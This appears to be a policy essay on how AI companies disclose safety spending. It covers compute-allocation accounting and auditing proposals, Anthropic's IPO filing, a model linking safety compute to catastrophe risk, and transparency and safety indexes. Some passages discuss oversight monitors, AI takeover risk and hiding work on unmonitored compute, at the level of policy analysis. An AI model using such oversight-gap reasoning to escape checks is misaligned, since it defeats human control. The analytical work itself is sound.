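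Readers quickly found problems with the count. It missed a separate website where Anthropic puts much of its safety research. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its effort on language models. All three companies also keep most of their research on improving those models secret but are often happy to publish safety findings, so a safety share based on publications will tend to be too high. The blogger acknowledged that his method gave a short post the same weight as a major project. Such a count is a reasonable way to see what companies choose to talk about, but not to estimate what they spend.

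Headcounts are a closer guide to spending, because companies pay a salary for each position. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote in March that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. Investment in these roles looked to her like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful models. She called this a rough estimate, and it could hardly be more precise, because job titles don't reliably show who works on safety. An engineer who builds filters against misuse may have the same title as one who makes the product faster, and many researchers divide their time between safety and other work.

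The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that headcounts can also be misleading. In early 2024, the team had about 25 people working on the control of superhuman AI, but they could not get the chips for their more ambitious ideas. Someone who knew only the headcount might have concluded that OpenAI was serious about the subject. Headcounts will become even less informative if AI agents take over more of the research, because a small team with a lot of compute could then do more than a large team without it.

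### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business and finances. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. According to its *Announcements*, the company began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November.

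Statements in an S-1 registration statement carry more legal risk than statements in a blog post. Once the registration takes effect, investors who buy the shares can sue over an important falsehood or a misleading omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they show they investigated properly. Investors can also sue for fraud over a false blog post, but they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Anthropic would therefore face a more credible threat of consequences for a false figure if it repeated its 6% in a registration statement. However, only investors could bring such a claim, and their damages would depend on their financial losses, not on any harm to the public.

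The filing gave outsiders their first detailed view of Anthropic's finances. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, mostly because shares that Anthropic owed to certain investors had risen in value. The operating loss was $1.3 billion. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when its compute costs rose by 77% and its revenue by 47%.

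None of this shows how much Anthropic spends on safety. American accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it went to safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a close reading by a blogger who follows AI safety and would have had good reason to highlight a safety figure, but none appears among its ten main points. Investors can learn that Anthropic took a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for matching its employees' charitable donations with company shares, and an equally precise figure for safety research would be useful.

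Strauss and O'Reilly run the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for better corporate reporting on AI. They identify two other gaps in Anthropic's disclosures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers and also supply it with computing power. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces, but Anthropic doesn't say how much it earns through each or how much it pays them. Strauss and O'Reilly add that Anthropic had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from these companies, although SEC rules require a company to disclose contracts on which it substantially depends.

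The other gap concerns tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token, but it doesn't report how many it sells, what each one costs to produce, or how much of the computing capacity it has ordered has arrived or is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly want these figures mainly so that investors can judge whether the company's enormous spending on compute will pay off, but the capacity figure would also help people interested in safety. Depending on the total, 6% of Anthropic's compute could be too little for important experiments or more than every university has, so nobody outside the company can tell how much its safety researchers have.

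Mowshowitz objects mainly to the tone. He thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to "pay real costs for safety" because it wanted investors to see it as a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic adjusted its account to its audience. It gave a figure for safety work in September, when it was addressing a public worried about AI, but in October it was addressing potential shareholders, some of whom would see a large safety budget as money that could have gone into products. However, companies write investor documents with their lawyers, in a cautious and repetitive style, so the tone may not tell us much about the company's priorities.

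Legal risk can also push companies to be candid. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A company has good reason to include such a warning if it could be sued for leaving it out.

Investors who dislike what Anthropic discloses will have little say over what it does next. Strauss and O'Reilly note that after the offering, its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust will choose four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares, which may hurt the company, but they can't outvote the founders. Strauss and O'Reilly think this makes good disclosure more important. It also means that disclosure to these investors puts less pressure on Anthropic than it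 would on a company they could control.

### Arguments against publishing the figures

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information about compute secret. A competitor that knew how many chips Anthropic was using for training, and for how long, could make a good guess about the size and timing of its next model. Disclosing only the percentage of compute used for safety would reveal much less. More sensitive figures could go only to governments or auditors, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests. A rule that applied to every company would also help, since no company would have to reveal more than its competitors. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that oil and gas producers already have to report their production, average sale price and average production cost, using common definitions.

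The objection that safety work and capabilities research overlap is harder to answer. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can make it less likely to do harm, and also makes it easier to sell. OpenAI's new monitoring system makes its riskiest work safer, but the company may also need the system to continue that work at all, in which case it looks more like an ordinary cost of production. An honest company could count either activity as safety spending or leave it out.

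*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a way to handle doubtful cases. It aims for a definition that regulators could use to limit the compute going into more capable models, even if companies relabelled their projects to get around it. The definition would sooner count some harmless work as capabilities research than let work that speeds up AI progress escape the limit. It also ignores activities that use very little compute, since these hardly affect the total.

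By the same principle, a company publishing its safety share would leave out anything that might also make models more capable. The published figure would be a minimum, so if a company reported 6%, readers could be fairly confident that at least 6% went to work done mainly for safety. But a company competing for a high score would get no credit for mixed work, even when it was the most useful safety research available. Reporting three categories (clearly safety, mixed, and everything else) would reduce this problem, though companies could still argue about where each project belonged.

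The remaining objection, which follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is that judging companies by their safety spending rewards effort instead of results. For example, if OpenAI's engineers found a way to catch just as many problems with a monitoring overhead of 5% instead of 20%, the company could afford to monitor far more of its work. But its safety spending would fall, and anyone ranking companies by that figure would rank it lower.

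Publishing other measures alongside the spending would help. Anthropic did this when it released a measure of how well it oversees its AI agents, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends using several metrics to make up for each other's weaknesses. This seems better than dropping the spending figure, because safety research results are hard to measure and may take years to appear, whereas a shortage of chips is visible immediately. Researchers with plenty of compute may still achieve nothing, but Kahn's sources were clear that a lack of it had held the Superalignment team back.

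Spending figures are therefore more useful for following one company over time, or checking whether it has kept a promise, than for ranking companies. Both uses depend on someone confirming the numbers. Under Lifland's proposal for verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), outside auditors would do this. If OpenAI had been required to publish a verified figure every quarter, people could have seen by late 2023 that the team was receiving far less compute than they had expected. OpenAI might still have refused to give the team the chips, but it would have had to do so publicly, while the team still existed.

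## How a verified public account of compute use would work

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposed requiring AI companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to safety research. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing how companies use their compute, so in November the project published a method for producing and checking those figures. Lifland argued for the method, and Larsen and Dean worked out the steps. They published quickly and say they have little confidence in any single detail.

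### From chip-hours to a published report

The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours, the dates and who started the job. For research, the entry also names the code and datasets, and links to any AI agent that launched the job and any further jobs that it launched. For a customer's request, it gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the conversation. One sample entry shows an employee's research job that took 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

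A new chip does more computing in an hour than an old one, so the company next converts all chip hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's older H100. Suppose safety researchers use 1,000 hours on old chips and everyone else uses 9,000 hours on new ones that are three times as fast. Safety then has 10% of the hours but less than 4% of the computing power (1,000 of 28,000). If the new chips were only twice as fast, the share would be just over 5%. The speed ratio between two chips can also vary by task, so people can disagree about which ratio to use, and Larsen and Dean want companies to publish theirs.

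People and AI models then sort the jobs by whether they might make models more capable. The company also estimates its idle capacity, which includes spare chips, machines that are down and new racks not yet in use. Without that estimate, an auditor couldn't reconcile the logged jobs with the chips the company has.

The company would publish the resulting shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would include the method that the company and its auditor used, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 research projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be selected.

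If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the true figure were 2%, a single sample would include one only 45% of the time, but six reports with fresh samples would include at least one about 97% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise a misclassified project from its description, which the company writes.

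Larsen and Dean want companies to report through a channel with penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They don't expect this to stop every lie, since employees could deceive their own executives. But a chief executive who is liable for a reported number has a strong reason to check it before signing, and the company might therefore do much of the checking itself.

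According to Lifland, an outside auditor must then establish that the compute it can see matches the published shares and that the company isn't using other compute it can't see. The second task may be possible because leading models can't be trained on a few office computers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a small number of companies have enough of it to train one.

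### One account, several safety shares

Larsen and Dean's invented company, which could report its safety share as 4%, 6% or 8%, would publish this full account:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company also trains on the results | 2% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
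| Idle | 7% |

The 2% counts towards capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66%. Adding the classifiers to both sides of the research share gives a fourth possible figure:

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | All research (4 of 68) | About 6% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All research and classifiers (8 of 72) | About 11% |

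All four figures are accurate. A company that reported the first this year and the last next year would seem to have nearly tripled its effort without reassigning any chips. A reader with the whole account can calculate any of the four and apply the same formula to a competitor.

Even the 4% may overstate safety research, because "other research" includes any research that does little to make models more capable, and some of that could be ordinary product development. The sampled project descriptions would give readers a rough idea of the mix, but a separate line for safety research would be better.

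Companies' existing accounts are much cruder. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more covers research, model development, internal use and free users, which cannot be separated. The figures also measure spending in dollars, not computing power.

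### What counts as capabilities research

The largest item in the account is hard to define. For Larsen and Dean, its central cases are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and using existing models to help with any of these.

Westover and Sheffield say that a definition should be hard to evade by relabelling projects, and that reasonable experts should mostly apply it in the same way. They don't require the experts to agree on how much an activity speeds up AI progress, which often can't be known in advance.

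Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements, but Westover and Sheffield reject this definition because a limit on capabilities work would then leave companies no compute for safety research or for customers. They also think outside access to models is good because it spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other things, but would consider dropping these two exemptions if their boundaries proved too hard to judge.

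That would suit a regulator trying to slow AI, but it would make the account useless for learning about safety, because safety research would be counted in the capabilities total.

Several common activities are hard to place:

- A customer's conversation can later become training data, so the same chip-hour both serves the customer and improves the next model. Larsen and Dean count it as capabilities work but show it separately.
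- A test for dangerous abilities also tells developers where a model is weak. Larsen and Dean put tests under internal use, which they divide between capabilities and safety.
- Filtering data usually makes a model better, but a company may also filter out instructions for making weapons.
- An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run helps customers, and also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

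Larsen and Dean argue that the exact line doesn't matter much, provided that companies can't make large capability gains with compute they have classed as something else. That seems right for limiting capabilities research, but small changes matter far more when judging safety spending. If the invented company reclassified two percentage points of its capabilities research as other research, capabilities research would fall from 64% to 62%, which few people would notice. Other research would rise from 4% to 6%, an increase of half.

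### How accurate the figures could be

Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company ordered to cut its capabilities research would have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even then. The figure is their own estimate for a system that no company has yet built.

An error of 6% would be small enough to distinguish a company that uses 66% of its compute on capabilities from one that uses 20%, but too large to compare companies' safety shares. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, it exceeds the entire share that the invented company uses for other research. If it is 6% of the capabilities figure, it is nearly four points, which is still about the size of that share.

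The main weaknesses are misclassified work and compute that never appears in the account. Larsen and Dean warn that both can happen without anyone deliberately lying, when staff who know which number their managers want settle each doubtful case in the same direction. They suggest that companies state in the report that neither has happened, so that someone is responsible if either has.

A company that only has to publish its figures has less to gain from cheating than one facing a legal limit, so the basic method may be good enough for disclosure alone. A company would still be tempted to cheat, though, if a high safety share helped it attract customers or recruits.

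### What a safety share reveals about risk

Suppose the auditor confirms that a company uses 5% of its compute for safety. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that links such shares to the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. It covers one company over 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers, and the chance of catastrophe in the model is 75%.

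In the model, danger grows as AI becomes more capable, while safety research builds up knowledge, S, that multiplies the danger by e^(−S). Each month adds 0.086 × y to S, where s is the safety share and

y = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns from the models it has already released. The other half depends on dedicated safety compute, which has diminishing returns. If a company uses 5% of its compute for safety, its learning rate y is 1. After 18 months its safety knowledge S is about 1.55, and the danger is 21% of what it would be with no safety knowledge. Raising the share to 14.8% almost triples the safety compute but raises y only to 1.36, which lowers the danger at month 18 to 12% of what it would be with no safety knowledge.

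Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, which gives the 75%. He then asks how far extra safety research could reduce the risk if customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months:

| Plan | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
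| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Capabilities research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |
| Customers give up compute early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |

The third plan stays within the limit only if customers could not have used the compute that becomes free once capabilities research ends. A finer-tuned version of the last plan starts with over a third of all compute in safety and gradually reduces that share, which lowers the risk to 51%. Safety research works better early because the knowledge reduces danger for the rest of the period. It also takes less away from customers, since the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at first.

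Companies with the same safety share can have very different risks. Under the last plan in the table, the company switches to 5% after about 12 months. For the remaining six months it would report the same shares as the company that had gone at full speed, although its risk over the whole period is 52% instead of 75%. The third plan has a slightly smaller safety share than the second but also a lower risk, because slower capabilities research gives safety researchers more time. Readers can therefore learn little about risk from one week's safety share, such as Anthropic's 6%, without the earlier figures and the rest of the account.

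These percentages depend on assumptions, not measurements. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the starting shares. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a reduction also taken from that example. The model therefore shows a large benefit from safety research partly because he assumed one. If the risk at full speed is 25%, and a pause reduces it in the same proportion, the best plan that takes compute only from customers lowers it to 14%. The model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. When Gan lets the danger continue, a fixed plan within the same limit on customers' losses leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

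The model is more useful for showing what outsiders would need to know. Gan lists four things to measure: research compute, customer use and idle capacity, progress in capabilities, and how much particular safety work reduces the assessed danger. Verified accounts could supply the figures for research compute, customer use and idle capacity, but the effect of safety work would remain largely a matter of judgement.

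### Disclosure without a slowdown

The AI Futures Project wants these accounts mainly as a step towards slowing AI down. In a second version of Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while 51% goes to customers and 11% to other research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a burst of progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They think the delay alone would probably not prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up a more lasting regime.

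Someone who rejects all of this could still want the accounts, to check a promise like OpenAI's 20% or to see whether a company's priorities match its advertising. Lifland makes a stronger argument in the other direction, that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips needs verified accounts, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute. For example, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic favours blocking companies from using their newest models internally, according to elifland and romeo's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). An auditor would still have to confirm that those models weren't running on unmonitored compute.

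Opponents of a slowdown may therefore resist the accounts because they could lead to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. It would encourage companies to move resources only once automated AI research had crossed a threshold of severe risk. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what "pacing" AI means in practice. Neither point is an argument against publishing the figures, and IFP's policy would be hard to carry out without similar information.

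Disclosure would require Anthropic to keep new records and have people judge thousands of computing jobs. The company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", as Gan quotes from its registration statement, and its 6% figure relied on best-effort labels. Concentrating on the largest jobs would greatly reduce the work.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An auditor who can inspect code, datasets and transcripts is an attractive target for spies. Some customers have agreements that stop the company from keeping their conversations, so nobody can check later how the company classified them. A full breakdown every two weeks, even in percentages alone, could show competitors when a big training run had started. Publishing each report a few months late would hide much of this, but the public would take longer to learn of a broken promise.

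It is uncertain whether auditors could verify such an account. Gan notes that cloud providers can already tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. Some of the institutions needed for these audits may be forming. Under a White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to have independent auditors assess the controls on their models. The accord doesn't require companies to devote any particular amount of compute to safety. To audit an account like Larsen and Dean's, those auditors would also need access to the job logs.

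## What companies' system documents contain

Most large AI companies publish documents about their models and how they tested them, so researchers can compare these documents, count what is missing and see how they change from year to year. No company yet publishes the compute account that Larsen and Dean propose.

### From datasheets to risk reports

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed, in "Datasheets for Datasets", that anyone releasing data for machine learning should publish a datasheet with it, as makers of electronic components do. The datasheet would explain why and how its creators collected the data, what it contained and what it was suitable for. A year later "Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues including Gebru, proposed a similar document for trained models. A model card would state the model's intended uses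 and report its accuracy separately for different groups of people. One sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gave error rates by age and gender.

Both were short documents, mainly for people deciding whether to use a particular dataset or model. System cards also cover the filters, usage rules and monitoring that a company puts around its model. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, for example, OpenAI described how its staff and software looked for customers who broke its rules, and when it would warn, suspend or ban them.

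More recently, companies have begun to publish risk reports, in which they assess how dangerous their models are and argue that their safeguards are good enough. These reports come closer to what Bovens means by an account, because the company has to justify a decision as well as describe a product.

### What a reader can check

OpenAI's disclosures about o3, a model it released in April 2025, show how much of such a document an outsider can verify. OpenAI published a system card and answered a long questionnaire for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can build many products on. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI's answers and the scorers' reasons for accepting or rejecting them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency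 Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI with 12 other companies.

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed about o3 | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad kinds of source, and the name of its web crawler | Whether the crawler visits a website and obeys a request to stay away |
| Size and design of the model | Nothing that earned a point | Nothing |
| Compute used in training | Nothing | Nothing |
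| Tests of abilities and risks | Results | Little, without the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests |
| Outside testers | Who they were | Whether they confirm that they did the work |
| Safeguards | What they were, which risks they addressed and how well they worked | Whether they block the requests that the outsider tries |

In the system card, OpenAI called its filtering of training data "rigorous" but did not list the steps. A reader can't tell from this whether the filter caught nearly everything it should have or only half.

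Test results are hard to interpret even when a company publishes them in full. If the questions in a test also appeared in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. A developer could measure and report this overlap, but none of the 13 companies did so adequately.

The o3 card was also vaguer than the GPT-4 card on some subjects, including enforcement. The GPT-4 card explained how OpenAI caught and punished rule-breakers. Wan and colleagues found little about enforcement in the o3 card beyond a remark that the model can refuse to make an image if a request may break the rules.

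As of mid-2026, no leading company had run a controlled experiment on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people do harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing one model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time. A system card published on release day comes too late to inform anyone about the risks of that internal use.

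### How the transparency index scores a company

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a company gets one point for each satisfactory disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use, including who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

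The researchers asked 23 companies to each report on their flagship model as of May 2025, but only seven agreed. The researchers chose six others that were too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, and compiled reports on them from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

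The first indicator is whether the developer discloses what methods it used to acquire its data. OpenAI answered that o3's training data included public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. It got no point, because the scorers could not tell exactly which methods it had used. In the index's example of a passing answer, an imaginary company says that it crawls the web, licenses data and generates some with AI models, but does not hire people to create data or use data from its own products. Because OpenAI wrote "including", readers can't tell whether it also trained o3 on text written by other models.

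OpenAI did get the point for naming its crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it.

A developer can earn a point without disclosing the information an indicator covers. For example, it can earn the point for the pay, location and legal protection of the people who create training data by saying that it does not know. Wan and colleagues introduced such allowances because some information belongs to a supplier or customer. IBM scored 80% on usage data and the business software company Writer scored 100%, although both said they lacked information about how customers use their models.

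Published information can also be hard to find. When the researchers compiled the six reports, they ran an AI agent alongside their own search, and on average it found relevant material that they had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators. The agent missed things too, and some of what it found was irrelevant. Ordinary customers will probably miss more than these specialists, who worked for weeks.

### What companies publish and what they withhold

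The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14. Among companies also scored in 2024, Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

Companies are most open about what they have to explain to customers anyway. The average company earned 69% of the points for disclosing its usage policy and 69% for disclosing how it releases and updates its model. It earned only 15% for the size and composition of its training data, 25% for usage data, 26% for compute and 29% for the model's impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental effects.

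One of the compute indicators is directly relevant to safety spending. To meet it, a company must disclose how it divides its computing power among the teams that build and release a model. IBM, Writer and the Chinese company DeepSeek met it, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not.

Google gave the index specific reasons for not disclosing some information. It said compute figures, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic gave the same brief statement about proprietary information for 27 indicators. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data.

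IBM earned all 34 points for inputs, so these obstacles don't make disclosure impossible. But IBM may not be a good guide to what the largest developers can disclose. It put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and competitors have far less to gain from copying a small model than one of the world's most capable. The CRFM also has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers say the partnership with IBM did not affect the scores, and the answers that earned IBM its points are available to read.

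The type of customer may explain more of the difference. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68. Companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 23. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions before buying. This fits Fung and colleagues' action cycle, in which disclosure works when buyers use the information in ordinary decisions. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

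The scores fit the unravelling theory less well. If readers treated silence as bad news, a company that became more secretive should have suffered for it. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, yet by the end of that period it was the most valuable private company in the world. It might have grown faster if it had been more open, but any penalty for silence was too small to stop its growth.

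### Did the index cause companies to disclose more?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by 21 points between October 2023 and May 2024, which looks like a success for public scoring. When the index began, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* quoted one of the index's leaders hoping the comparison would motivate companies to be more open. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first round, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

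However, the researchers had changed how they gathered evidence. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, which the index then published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and three companies, including Writer, earned about half of their points this way. The index caused some of this disclosure, because companies were responding to the researchers' request. But this doesn't show that companies disclosed more because a low score had embarrassed them, or that any company had changed how it built its models. Several companies, for example, gained points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data.

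A stronger sign of influence would be companies continuing to disclose such facts for new models without being asked. But Mistral, which wrote its own report in 2024, did not write one in 2025, and its score for inputs fell from 15 to zero. It had also switched from a model that anyone could download to a closed one, which may explain part of the fall. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, wrote a report in both years but in 2025 withheld training compute and energy figures that it had given the year before.

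Companies can also refuse to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a business that sells to enterprises, although the three highest scorers also sell to enterprises.

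IBM provides the best evidence of the index's influence. Its score rose from 64 to 95, and almost all its answers followed the format of the examples the researchers had supplied. Some companies also set up internal procedures for producing their reports. These could have a lasting effect if they lead managers to collect facts that nobody had collected before. They could also become a routine for earning points, like the teaching to the test that critics feared in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

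### Did transparency fall in 2025?

The 17-point fall in the average between 2024 and 2025 is as hard to interpret as the earlier rise. One reason is that the index covered different companies. The averages below come from the published scores:

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The four scored for the first time in 2025 | – | 22 |

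The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, roughly a third of the 17-point headline drop. About half of the drop came from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored poorly. Most of the rest came from companies that had scored well in 2024 but were no longer included.

Even the 6 points may not represent a real decline, because the questions also changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised versions of old ones, and only nine were the same. Some revisions made points harder to earn. In 2024 a developer could pass an indicator with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

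The cleanest comparison uses the nine unchanged indicators and the nine companies that appeared in both years. Wan and colleagues found several cases in which a company became less open:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- Meta had said that it used 16,000 chips of a particular type. For its newer model, it gave the type of chip and the total hours but not the number of chips.

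Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, whereas its report on Llama 2 had described the kinds of requests the model should refuse.

These examples are better evidence that some companies withdrew information than the averages are. But they are only examples, and Wan and colleagues give no total for the nine unchanged indicators, so we can't say how much the industry changed. The small rise from 37 in 2023 to 41 in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because new questions and a new way of collecting answers were introduced between those years.

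### Grading safety as well as openness

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to judge how responsibly companies behave as well as how much they publish. For its July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling extremely capable AI), governance, and information sharing. They used company documents, press reports, results from standard safety tests, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, with an A worth 4 and a C worth 2.

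Eight of the nine companies also appear in the 2025 transparency index:

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety index) | 41 | C (2.01) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F (0.47) |
| Meta | 31 | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba (Alibaba Cloud in the safety index) | 26 | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | 18 | F (0.33) |
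| xAI | 14 | F (0.65) |

The ninth company, Z.ai of China, received a D-. Existential safety was the weakest area, with no company above a D+.

The same three companies lead both lists, but this is weak evidence that open companies are safer. Both projects rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that describes its precautions well tends to do well in both. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Information sharing also makes up a sixth of the institute's overall score, so openness counts directly.

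DeepSeek disclosed much more than OpenAI about its model's design and the compute behind it, but it had published no safety framework and failed four of the six areas in the safety index. An engineer who wants to understand or adapt a model may learn more from DeepSeek's documents, while someone worried about misuse will find more in OpenAI's.

One objection to the safety index is that an advocacy group runs it. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and it has an interest in showing that companies regulate themselves badly. Its staff chose the graders, the indicators and the evidence, though they did not award the grades. Most of the graders are academics, but one leads a campaign group for AI regulation and another founded an organisation concerned with AI risk. Two of the indicators also reward companies for cooperating with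 the institute's own work. One gives credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

The objection is stronger against the grades than against the ranking. A strict panel may give a C where a lenient one would give a B, but it would lower every company's grade. The ranking could still be biased if the panel favoured companies whose leaders talk about extinction. Mistral's leaders play down such risks, and this lowered its grade, although it also did badly on ordinary safety tests. The institute publishes its evidence, so a sceptic could grade the companies again. But it keeps individual graders' marks confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the campaigners on the panel marked more harshly than the others.

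The most important finding for accountability is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped published pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Because the pledges were in writing, outsiders could see the retreat and the press could criticise it. But publication did not stop these four leading companies from weakening or dropping them.

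### Truth, use and safety

People who score documents can confirm that a company made a statement, but usually not that the statement is true. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official company reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. If OpenAI had listed how it acquired data in the required form but left out one method, the scorers would probably still have given it the point. They could catch an answer that contradicted public information, but not one that contradicted a private log. Checking an answer against private information requires access to the company's records or staff, of the kind METR has had at Anthropic.

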